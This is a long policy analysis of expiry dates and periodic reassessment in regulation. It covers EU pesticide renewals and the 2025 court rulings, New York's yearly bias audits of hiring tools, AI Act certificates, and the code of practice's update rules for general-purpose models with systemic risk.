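The active substance in a pesticide is the ingredient that kills the weed, insect or fungus. The Commission approves active substances for the whole EU, and member states then authorise the products that contain them. A first approval lasts at most 10 years and a renewal at most 15. The General Court, one of the EU's two main courts, explained in *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025) that EU legislators limited approvals so that substances which later turn out to carry unacceptable risks do not stay on the market.

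A manufacturer that wants a renewal must apply at least three years before the approval expires. One member state, with the help of a second, assesses the evidence and writes a draft report. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) collects comments on the draft, can ask the applicant for more data, and publishes its conclusion. The Commission then proposes a decision to a committee of member states. Every step except the Commission's final decision has a deadline, and the whole procedure should take no more than three years.

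Article 17 of the pesticides regulation requires the Commission to postpone an expiry date if its decision is likely to come too late "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant". The postponement lasts as long as the Commission needs to examine the application, and the applicant does not have to request it. This protects a manufacturer that has done everything on time from losing its product because the authority is slow. But it also keeps the substance on the market when the review is late, which an expiry date should prevent.

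Boscalid, a fungicide made by BASF, shows how long a renewal review can take. The EU approved it for ten years from August 2008, and the renewal application arrived in June 2015, just over three years before the approval expired. The two member states assessing it published their draft report in November 2018, after the original expiry date. In August 2019, EFSA asked for more information on 122 points, and the applicant replied within about six weeks. The authorities later needed more time to assess whether boscalid disrupts hormones. The Commission extended the approval by one year five times, and then until 15 April 2026. By that date, the ten-year approval would have lasted almost 18 years without a renewal decision.

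### Glyphosate's expiry dates

Glyphosate is a widely used weedkiller. Its dates appear in the General Court's *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025).

| Date of decision | What happened | New expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2001 | First approval, from 1 July 2002 | 30 June 2012 |
| May 2011 | Later date in a new list of approved substances | 31 December 2015 |
| 20 October 2015 | Extension | 30 June 2016 |
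| 29 June 2016 | Extension | Six months after an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency, or 31 December 2017 if that came first |
| 12 December 2017 | Renewal | 15 December 2022 |
| 2 December 2022 | Extension | 15 December 2023 |
| 28 November 2023 | Renewal | 15 December 2033 |

The first approval was supposed to last ten years, but the Commission did not decide on a renewal until more than fifteen years had passed. In 2016 it granted an extension one day before the approval would have lapsed.

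A shortage of reviewers explains only part of the delays. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA found that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The member states could not agree on a renewal in 2016, and several wanted an opinion from the European Chemicals Agency first. More staff might have produced that opinion sooner but could not have resolved the governments' disagreement.

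The 2022 delay had more to do with workload. EFSA asked the applicant for more information in March, and in May the two agencies warned that their conclusion would be late. According to the Commission, the public consultation had brought in a lot of new material, and the amount of literature on glyphosate was unprecedented. EFSA's new completion date was July 2023, seven months after the approval's expiry date.

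The expiry dates did have some effect. Because of them, the authorities had to reconsider a controversial product repeatedly, and in 2017 the Commission renewed its approval for only five years when it could have granted fifteen. If the approval had had no expiry date, someone would first have had to persuade the Commission to reopen the case.

### The 2025 court rulings

Three environmental groups asked the Commission to review extensions for glyphosate, boscalid and another fungicide, dimoxystrobin. The Commission refused, and the groups went to court. On 19 November 2025 the General Court annulled all three refusals. It did not ban any of the substances, and glyphosate's renewal until 2033 was not part of the case.

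The court ruled that extensions must be temporary and exceptional, and that the Commission may not grant them automatically or systematically. The Commission has to work out how much time the review of each substance still needs and extend the approval by that much. It had argued that a short extension, repeated if necessary, was better than a long one, but the court found this approach unlawful, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025).

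Each boscalid extension put off the decision for one more year, often in almost the same words, although short extensions sound more cautious because they bring the case back every year. With a realistic estimate of the remaining work, the public would have known in 2018 that the review was years from completion, and someone might have asked for more staff.

In the boscalid case, the court also ruled that repeated extensions must not keep a substance on the market for much longer than its original approval period, because the renewal system would then have no practical effect. The court did not set an exact limit.

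The glyphosate ruling concerned responsibility for the delay. Aurelia Stiftung, a German bee-protection group, argued that gaps in the applicant's data had slowed the review. The Commission replied that the application had been complete enough to accept and that requests for more data were normal. The court found this reply insufficient because an applicant can meet every deadline and still cause a delay by sending poor data. The Commission therefore has to examine what the applicant did. The court did not decide whether the glyphosate applicant was at fault.

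A company with a product on sale gains from a slow review. If it gets an extension regardless of the quality of its data, it has little reason to submit complete data at the start. An AI developer could have the same incentive if its approval continued while it was slow to give reviewers access to the model.

Dimoxystrobin had the worst outcome, because farmers used it for years past its expiry date and it then failed its review. The extension at issue in the General Court's *PAN Europe v Commission* (2025) was its sixth, and the EU eventually refused to renew its approval. In *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides*, PAN Europe, the campaign group that brought the case, describes delays of up to ten years for many substances and says the Commission continued to propose extensions after the ruling.

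### The proposal for unlimited pesticide approvals

Less than a month after the rulings, on the same day as its proposal on devices, the Commission proposed making approvals of pesticide active substances indefinite by default. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes comprehensive package to simplify rules*, Commission vice-president Valdis Dombrovskis told the press that carrying out renewals and targeted reassessments when there are scientific reasons would make the system more agile. Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to cut administrative costs by roughly 25 to 35% and to give regulators more time for the substances that pose the greatest risks.

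Some substances would still get time-limited approvals. *European Commission confirms weakening of pesticide legislation* (Dupré and Kpenou, 2025) lists "candidates for substitution", which the EU wants to replace with safer substances, and substances whose risk assessment has uncertainties or data gaps. The Commission added the second group after critics had seen a leaked draft. As with breakthrough devices, the Commission would keep expiry dates where the evidence is weakest.

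The French group Générations Futures counted 49 synthetic substances, including glyphosate, that would gain unlimited approval if the law took effect on 1 January 2027, according to PAN Europe's *Pesticide Action Network raises alarm over 49 pesticides facing unlimited approval* (2026). The Commission had not published a clear list, so the count rests on an opponent's reading of the draft.

The main objection to unlimited approvals is that companies would no longer have to produce new evidence at renewal. Friends of the Earth Europe's *Food omnibus destroying pesticide safeguards to please industry* says that regular re-evaluations are the only times when companies have to update their safety information. This is a little overstated, because companies must already report new signs of harm when they learn of them, but that duty does not require them to look for harm. At renewal, the company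 has to show that its substance meets current standards. Under an unlimited approval, a regulator or an outside scientist would first have to find a reason to reopen the case, perhaps without the money to run the studies.

In PAN Europe's *‘Food and feed safety omnibus’ threatens pesticide rules*, opponents also criticised the lack of an impact assessment for the leaked draft. The Commission also produced no impact assessment for its device proposal, which it called a set of targeted simplifications. In February 2026, the Parliament and the Council were examining the pesticide proposal.

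### When reviewers cannot finish in time

An expiry date forces a decision only if the reviewers can finish in time. If they can't, the authority has to withdraw a product that may be safe or let it stay on the market without a new assessment. The EU let both medical devices and pesticides stay, using a special law for devices and routine extensions for pesticides. Withdrawing devices would have put patients at risk, and withdrawing pesticides would have punished companies for official delays. Once manufacturers expect an extension, the date puts much less pressure on them or the reviewers.

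The Commission's answer is fewer compulsory reviews. Its opponents can reply that Europe needs more reviewers rather than approvals with no time limit, and some evidence supports them. Gemmell (2026), in *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification*, blames the device backlog on a shortage of notified bodies. The Commission acknowledges that there were very few when the new rules took effect, and there are now 51 for ordinary medical devices. Since the shortage has already begun to ease, it would be odd to abolish renewals because of it. In the boscalid case, the Commission conceded that member states had systemic problems meeting deadlines, which more assessors could help to solve.

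The Commission could object that qualified reviewers are scarce and that checking a familiar syringe every five years wastes their time, but that is a better reason to lengthen the intervals than to abolish them. Renewing low-risk products every ten years instead of every five would halve the work on them and still give each one a review deadline. The pesticides regulation already allows renewals of up to 15 years, and its preamble calls for approval periods proportionate to the risk.

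An authority that put expiry dates on AI models would need to estimate how many renewals to expect each year and hire enough people before the first came due. It would also have to stagger the dates for models already in use, to avoid a queue like the one for devices.

Some reviews would still run late, so the rules should specify in advance what happens then. A starting point, from the General Court's glyphosate ruling, is to grant an extension only after checking whether the applicant contributed to the delay. The court also noted in the boscalid case that the Commission may restrict a substance's use before its review is complete. An AI authority with the same power could let a model stay in service during a late review but suspend the uses that worried it most.

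## AI rules that already require repeat assessment: New York hiring tools and European high-risk systems

Some AI systems already need a new assessment after a fixed time. New York City requires a new bias audit of automated hiring tools every year, and the European Union's AI Act limits certificates for some high-risk systems to four or five years. The New York requirement took effect in July 2023, so there is evidence of how employers have responded. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so for now only the legal text is available.

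### New York City's one-year limit

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool, and notify candidates or employees.

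New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to keep using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. Each audit in effect has an expiry date, after which the employer can't use the tool without a new audit.

This differs from the renewal of a pesticide approval because no authority decides whether the tool can stay in use. The employer hires an auditor and publishes the figures, so a slow regulator can't cause a backlog and there is no need for extensions like those the EU gave glyphosate. The law also sets no pass mark. An employer may keep using a tool that did badly, although the employer could then face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

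The law also does not require a new audit when the tool changes. If a vendor replaces the underlying model two months after an audit, the employer can rely on that audit for another ten months.

### What the audit calculates

The main figure is the impact ratio. For a tool that accepts or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one.

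Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interviews. The selection rate is 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75 for women and 1 for men. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not set 0.8 as a limit.

If a tool gives each applicant a score instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. In both cases the auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The results for small groups are unreliable because one more success among ten applicants raises the selection rate by ten percentage points. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

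The ratio depends on who applied as well as on the software. An employer that starts recruiting from different universities may get a different ratio from the same tool, so a yearly audit can find something new even if the vendor hasn't changed the software.

Comparing one year's audit with the next is hard. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) reports that the city left many details to auditors, including how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. If a new auditor reports a better ratio, the tool may have improved or the auditor may have used different data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met when they automated the calculations. They work for a company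 that developed software for these audits, which gives them both practical experience and a commercial interest.

### Looking for audits at 391 employers

The best-known study of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), in which Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

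The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have used one and concluded that the law did not cover it. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. An employer whose recruiters give a tool's score no more weight than an interview can reasonably decide that it needs no audit. The employer makes that judgment itself and does not have to publish it.

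From outside, an employer with no covered tool looks the same as one ignoring the law, which is the problem the study's title refers to. The students may also have missed some documents because employers did not always make them easy to find, though an applicant would have had the same trouble.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. It also criticises employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them.

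Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers with bad results had good reason to drop the tool, or to decide that the law did not cover it, before publishing anything. Most hiring tools might treat groups fairly evenly, but the published audits provide little evidence about tools that nobody audited or whose audits stayed private.

An expiry date works only if somebody can see that it has passed. The EU publishes the expiry dates of pesticide approvals, so campaigners could count the extensions. New York has no list of the employers that use hiring tools. If an employer lets its audit lapse and takes the old summary off its website, it looks like one that has stopped using the tool.

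### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's enforcement. The review called it "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

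The department had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's business guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These were only potential breaches, and the state auditors would have had as much trouble as the students in telling whether the law covered a given tool. Even so, a few borderline cases can't explain the gap between one and 17.

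According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Applicants often did not know that a tool had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. A regulator that relies on complaints is therefore likely to miss the employers that disclose least.

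The penalties are also small, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using an unaudited tool for 30 days could cost up to $44,000. A large employer might still consider this a modest risk if it thinks the city will never notice.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and they expect more structured enforcement to follow. Until it does, New York's experience offers little evidence on whether one year is the right interval, because too few employers have published even one audit.

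### Which European systems need a certificate

The AI Act sets many more requirements for high-risk systems than Local Law 144 sets for hiring tools, including requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. Only some assessments involve a notified body, and only those can lead to a certificate that expires.

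The Act's high-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas of use, and Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts and toys. Under Annex I, an AI system is generally high-risk if it either is a regulated product or has a safety function in one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment.

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessment. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law from July 2026, amended these rules.

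| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest validity of a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years if a notified body does it; otherwise there is no certificate |
| Other biometric systems, such as those for which no official standard exists | A notified body, or in some cases a public authority | Four years |
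| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, or justice and elections | The provider | No certificate |
| AI in regulated products, if the product goes to a notified body | A notified body | Five years |
| AI in regulated products, if the manufacturer may assess the product itself using official standards | The manufacturer | No certificate |

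Of the eight areas in Annex III, only biometrics can involve a certificate. That area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. Hiring tools fall under employment, so in the EU their providers can assess them once, without an outside assessor, and have no certificate to renew. In New York, the same tools may need an independent audit every year.

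Even in biometrics, certificates may become less common. Providers must use a notified body until official standards are published, and the standards are late. After that, a provider that follows them in full can do the assessment itself.

The Digital Omnibus has also reduced the number of products that need certificates. It moved machinery out of the AI Act's main system, and the Commission must instead add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the parts of the Act that the law lists, which include post-market monitoring and incident reporting but not Article 44, which sets the expiry dates. The Omnibus also says that AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A separate Commission proposal would take medical devices out of most of the Act as well.

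The rules could also become stricter. Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas without a full new law. It must consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. The backlog in medical devices suggests the second condition could be harder to meet.

### How certificates work

Article 44 of the EU AI Act limits a conformity certificate to five years for AI systems covered by Annex I and four years for those covered by Annex III. If the provider asks, the notified body can re-assess the system and extend the certificate by up to the same period, as many times as necessary. The Digital Omnibus left this article unchanged.

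The first assessment has two parts, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and maintaining AI systems. It also examines the technical documentation for the specific system, and can access the data used to train and test it. If the provider's tests are unconvincing, the notified body must run its own. It can demand access to the trained model only after other methods have proved insufficient.

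Article 44 requires the re-assessment for a renewal to follow the applicable procedure but does not otherwise specify what it must cover. A notified body could ask for information about outside developments, as the rules on medical devices require. However, the article does not clearly prevent a provider from resubmitting its original tests with a few updates.

Between renewals, the notified body must carry out periodic audits of the quality management system and may test the certified AI systems again. The Act sets no interval for these audits. The original Article 43 did not apply this requirement to AI in regulated products, but the revised version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does. EU legislators called this a technical correction, but it means that an AI system in a lift, for example, could get some scrutiny during the five years its certificate is valid.

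If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects whether the system meets the requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts.

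The provider of a certified AI system must tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. If a face-recognition system is certified for finding missing people, the provider would have to report retraining it on new photographs, which could change its error rates, or selling it for crowd control, which would change its purpose. The provider would not have to report a redesigned menu. The notified body decides whether a reported change requires a full new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate.

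For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider described in advance. This resembles the change control plans that the FDA authorises for medical devices.

Without a certificate, the provider decides whether a change is substantial and, if so, carries out the new assessment itself. A provider that finds assessments expensive has a reason to call its changes minor.

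The provider may also fail to notice a change, as could have happened in the age-check case. Replacing the model behind another company's CV-ranking tool could well be a substantial modification even when the model's developer does it, because the definition does not depend on who made the change.

The Act deals with this partly through contracts. A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The agreement could require a supplier to give notice before replacing a model. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by large fines, which gives suppliers a stronger reason to cooperate.

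Better attacks and better tests do not count as modifications, since the system itself stays the same. Renewal is therefore the only fixed date on which a certified system must be reassessed. A self-assessed hiring tool has no renewal date, so its reassessment depends on monitoring.

### Monitoring after release

Article 72 requires the provider of every high-risk AI system, certified or not, to run a post-market monitoring system. Throughout the AI system's lifetime, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance to check that it still meets the requirements. The data can come from organisations that use the AI system or from other sources.

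That duty is demanding on paper, but the Act doesn't require a periodic safety report like the yearly updates for higher-risk medical devices. The provider of a hiring tool could collect data for years with no deadline for making a new overall judgment.

The provider must write a monitoring plan. The Commission originally had to adopt a compulsory template for it, but the amended article calls only for guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that this gives providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their organisation. The change may also make plans harder to compare. If the guidance is published on the last possible day, providers of hiring tools will have three months to use it before their main duties begin.

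### The new dates and the systems already on sale

The Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU legislators blamed delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, not the articles on assessments, certificates and monitoring. But the postponed sections define high-risk systems and require providers to have them assessed, so the other articles can have little practical effect until those sections apply.

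A biometric certificate that starts in December 2027 could run until December 2031 without renewal. METR's estimate for GPT-5, by comparison, rose by more than half in five months.

Many systems may never need an assessment. Under Article 111, the Act's requirements apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the system's type and model, including copies sold later. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the tool to new customers for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

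Besides delaying the first assessments, the postponement therefore gave companies 16 more months to put Annex III systems on the market and qualify for the exemption. For AI in regulated products, it gave them two more years, because the original cut-off for the exemption was 2 August 2026 for both groups.

The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A company that redesigns its hiring tool to reduce bias could bring it under the full requirements, while a competitor that changes nothing stays exempt. But most software companies update their products often, so many systems will probably lose the exemption before long. How many do depends largely on how authorities interpret "significant", especially when a provider replaces only the underlying model.

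Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. EU legislators could have set a similar date, perhaps a later one, for private employers and banks. That would at least have ensured that every old system was assessed once.

### One year or four

The two laws differ in almost every respect that matters for an expiry date.

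| | Local Law 144 | AI Act certificates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest time between assessments | One year | Four or five years |
| Systems covered | Tools that carry enough weight in hiring or promotion | Some biometric systems and some AI in regulated products |
| Assessor | An independent auditor | Usually a notified body |
| Result needed | None, but the employer must publish it | The system must meet the Act's requirements |
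| After a major change | No new audit until the year is over | New assessment |
| Highest penalty | $1,500 per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company |

New York can require an audit every year partly because the audit is narrow. An auditor with good data needs little more than arithmetic to calculate impact ratios. In Europe, a notified body has to examine a company's procedures, documentation and training data, and doing that every year would take far more assessors than Europe is likely to have.

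Regulators could combine these approaches by requiring a short standard test every year and a full assessment every four. In the EU, notified bodies could come close to this by repeating a few important tests at each periodic audit, which they already have the power to do. Legislators would have to add the yearly test for self-assessed systems, and New York's bias audit is an obvious model for hiring tools.

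The EU partly addresses the problem the students ran into by requiring providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it is used in a listed area, must still register it and keep a written explanation that authorities can request. The Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form for these systems but kept the duty to register. A regulator can therefore look up who has claimed an exemption and ask why, which New York's department can't do. However, the database lists systems and their providers but not the private employers that use them, and a provider that ignores the law won't appear in it.

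## European duties for released general-purpose models with systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are used in many AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers do not need certificates like those required for some high-risk systems, so there is no certificate to expire. But developers of the most capable models have safety duties for as long as they offer the models. Most leading Western developers have also signed a code of practice. Under it, they commit to updating the safety reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with several exceptions.

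### Article 55 and the code of practice

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose models with systemic risk". These models match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could therefore cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against theft and intrusion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed these four duties when the code came out. Article 55 sets no schedule for repeating the tests after release.

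*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets the intervals and explains in detail how a developer can fulfil the duties in Article 55. The European Commission appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's chapter on safety and security. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the wider process, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

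Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed the code as an adequate way for signatories to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory broke the law.

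The same page lists 21 signatories of the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Mistral AI. xAI signed just the safety chapter, which applies only to the few signatories whose models carry systemic risk.

Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. If they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU, they must comply with Article 55 but not with the code's six-month interval. They could try to persuade the Commission that a different schedule is adequate.

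According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can withdraw from the code at any time, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, will review the text at least every two years.

### Stating in advance when the safety argument would fail

Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, which must include four that the code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then analyses each risk and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If not, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

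The signatory then gives the AI Office a Model Report justifying its conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. The report is therefore not a licence, and a signatory that updates it late does not lose permission to offer the model.

Measure 7.2 also requires the developer to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its justification depends on the model failing a certain hacking exercise even with a very large token budget, or on there being no known general method for getting past its filters. This resembles the scope in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, but the sketch also had a time limit, which Measure 7.2 does not require.

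When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the developer must leave a safety margin for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. In principle, a developer with a wide margin needs to reassess less often. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin and gives no figure, so two developers could make very different allowances for the same year of progress in elicitation.

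The AI Office sees the whole report, apart from anything national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outside researcher may therefore discover that one of the developer's conditions has been met without knowing that the developer had listed it.

### Testing and monitoring after release

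Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in its Safety and Security Framework. The Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. A developer can base the trigger points on time, the computing power used to train or run the model, who has access to it, or the tools available to it. For instance, it might rerun a set of hacking tasks every three months and whenever it lets customers use much larger token budgets. AISI's results with larger token budgets are a good reason to include the second trigger. If the lighter tests give a worrying result, the developer must test more thoroughly or repeat the full assessment.

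Measure 1.3 requires the developer to assess the Framework itself every 12 months, counting from the model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate or that staff aren't following it. The assessment covers whether the developer's procedures suit its models, including those it expects to offer over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures. This is a periodic review of the developer, much like the quality management audits that notified bodies carry out, and a developer could pass it without retesting any old models.

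Measure 3.5 of the code requires post-market monitoring until the developer stops offering the model. The code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse.

The same measure also requires signatories to give free access to the model to independent outside evaluators, who can look for dangerous skills that monitoring would miss. Evaluators must get the most capable version on sale, the model's written reasoning where it exists, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a skill or is declining to use it, and an attacker who gets past the refusals could use any skill the model has.

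The code by Samwald and colleagues also protects the evaluators. A developer may not sue or lock out those who follow certain rules, such as leaving user data alone, and it may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. But the code requires only an "adequate" number of evaluators, and the developer selects them using criteria it writes.

If a developer finds that a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires it to act before it continues to offer the model. It must restrict access, withdraw the model or recall it, as necessary, which would be much harder with an open-weight model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This is the closest the code comes to an expiry date, because permission to continue depends on a current finding that the risks are acceptable. However, the developer makes that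 finding itself, and Measure 4.2 doesn't set a date by which it must reassess the risks.

### When the developer must update the Model Report

Measure 7.6 sets out two routes to an update, one through events and one through the calendar. A signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its safety justification. The code gives five examples:

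1. One of the conditions that the developer listed under Measure 7.2 has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, its behavioural tendencies or what its surroundings allow it to do have changed materially, or will. Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use can all have this effect.
3. People's use of the model, or the way companies build it into their products, has changed materially or will.
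4. A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
5. Developments have made the earlier tests a poor guide to behaviour in the real world, have materially improved the best available evaluation methods, or suggest for some other reason that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

Only the second and third examples mention changes to the model or its use, and even those can happen without the developer altering the weights. The fourth covers accidents with other companies' models, much as the nuclear safety factors cover experience from other plants. The fifth covers progress in testing, which does not count as a modification under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems.

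The developer must finish a triggered update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for the update. If the developer is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the update and the full assessment before it offers the changed version.

The calendar route applies to models that are among the signatory's most capable on the market. The developer must give the AI Office an updated report on each of these at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

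- The model's capabilities, tendencies and surroundings have not changed since the last report or update.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- For every systemic risk identified, the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model.

Both routes require a full risk assessment, but the developer may reuse any part of the previous one that is still appropriate. The updated report must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. The AI Office could use the changelog to spot a report that has hardly changed, but not to tell whether the developer searched thoroughly for reasons to change it.

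For the third exception, the reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment and have a Model Report at the AI Office. The developer then has to show that the other model raises no materially different danger, scores no higher on quick tests apart from negligible differences, and has no weaker safeguards or other features that would make it materially riskier. A model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the reference, even if nobody assessed it under the code. This is likely to help mainly developers some way behind the frontier, because today's top models would score well above most models of that age.

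### How an old model leaves the six-month schedule

A model can stop needing six-monthly updates when its developer releases a clearly better one, because the old model is then no longer among the company's most capable. The code doesn't define how many models can be in that group, so a company with a large model, a cheaper one and a specialised coding model would have to decide which of them count.

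Giving the newest model priority in reviews makes some sense, since it usually poses the greatest danger and reviewers' time is limited. But the old model may still have far more users, and its safeguards may be weaker than its successor's. Attackers have also had longer to study them.

The exception for unchanged models is harder to defend, because an assessment can become inaccurate even if the model stays the same, as METR's two estimates for GPT-5 showed. The developer of such a model could argue that no scheduled update was due because it had changed nothing itself.

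Measure 7.6 counts access to new tools and more computing power as changes in what a model can do, and the code's glossary describes elicitation as technical work that enhances a model's capabilities. An outside reviewer could therefore argue that a model changes whenever other companies learn to elicit more capability from it, in which case few models would stay unchanged for six months. The code does not settle whether this reading is right, and the developer is the first to apply the code.

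Under either reading, the five triggers continue to apply. If researchers publish a much better test for hacking skills, a developer may have to update its report on a model that it has neither changed nor promoted for a year. In practice, a missed scheduled update is easier for the AI Office to notice than an ignored trigger, because the date alone is enough to show that an update is late. To notice an ignored trigger, the AI Office has to know about the event and disagree with the developer about its importance.

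### An example with dates

Suppose a signatory releases a new top model on Tuesday 2 March 2027. The table covers the model for just over a year, on the assumption that each update sent to the AI Office restarts the six-month period.

| Date | What happens | What the code requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 February 2027 | Release is two weeks away | The developer must have its Framework in force by this date |
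| 2 March 2027 | Release | The full assessment is complete and the AI Office has the Model Report. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, an interim report is enough until 23 March |
| 14 June 2027 | The developer lets the model browse the web and run programs | The developer must finish a new full assessment and an updated report before this date. If it signs off the update on 9 June, the AI Office must have it by 16 June |
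| 9 August 2027 | Outside evaluators tell the developer about a method that doubles the model's success on hacking tasks | An update within a reasonable time. In this example, the AI Office receives it on 20 September |
| 2 March 2028 | One year since release | An assessment of the Framework |
| 20 March 2028 | Six months since the last update | Normally an updated report, but the developer can skip it because a more capable model is due on 10 April |
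| 10 April 2028 | The successor goes on sale | A full assessment and a Model Report for the successor |
| After 10 April 2028 | The old model stays on sale | Monitoring, incident reports and triggered updates, but probably no more scheduled ones |

In June, the developer checks the new tools before releasing them to customers, but the AI Office might receive the updated report two days after the launch, because the code gives a developer five business days to submit an update after signing it off. The AI Office could then object only after people had started using the tools.

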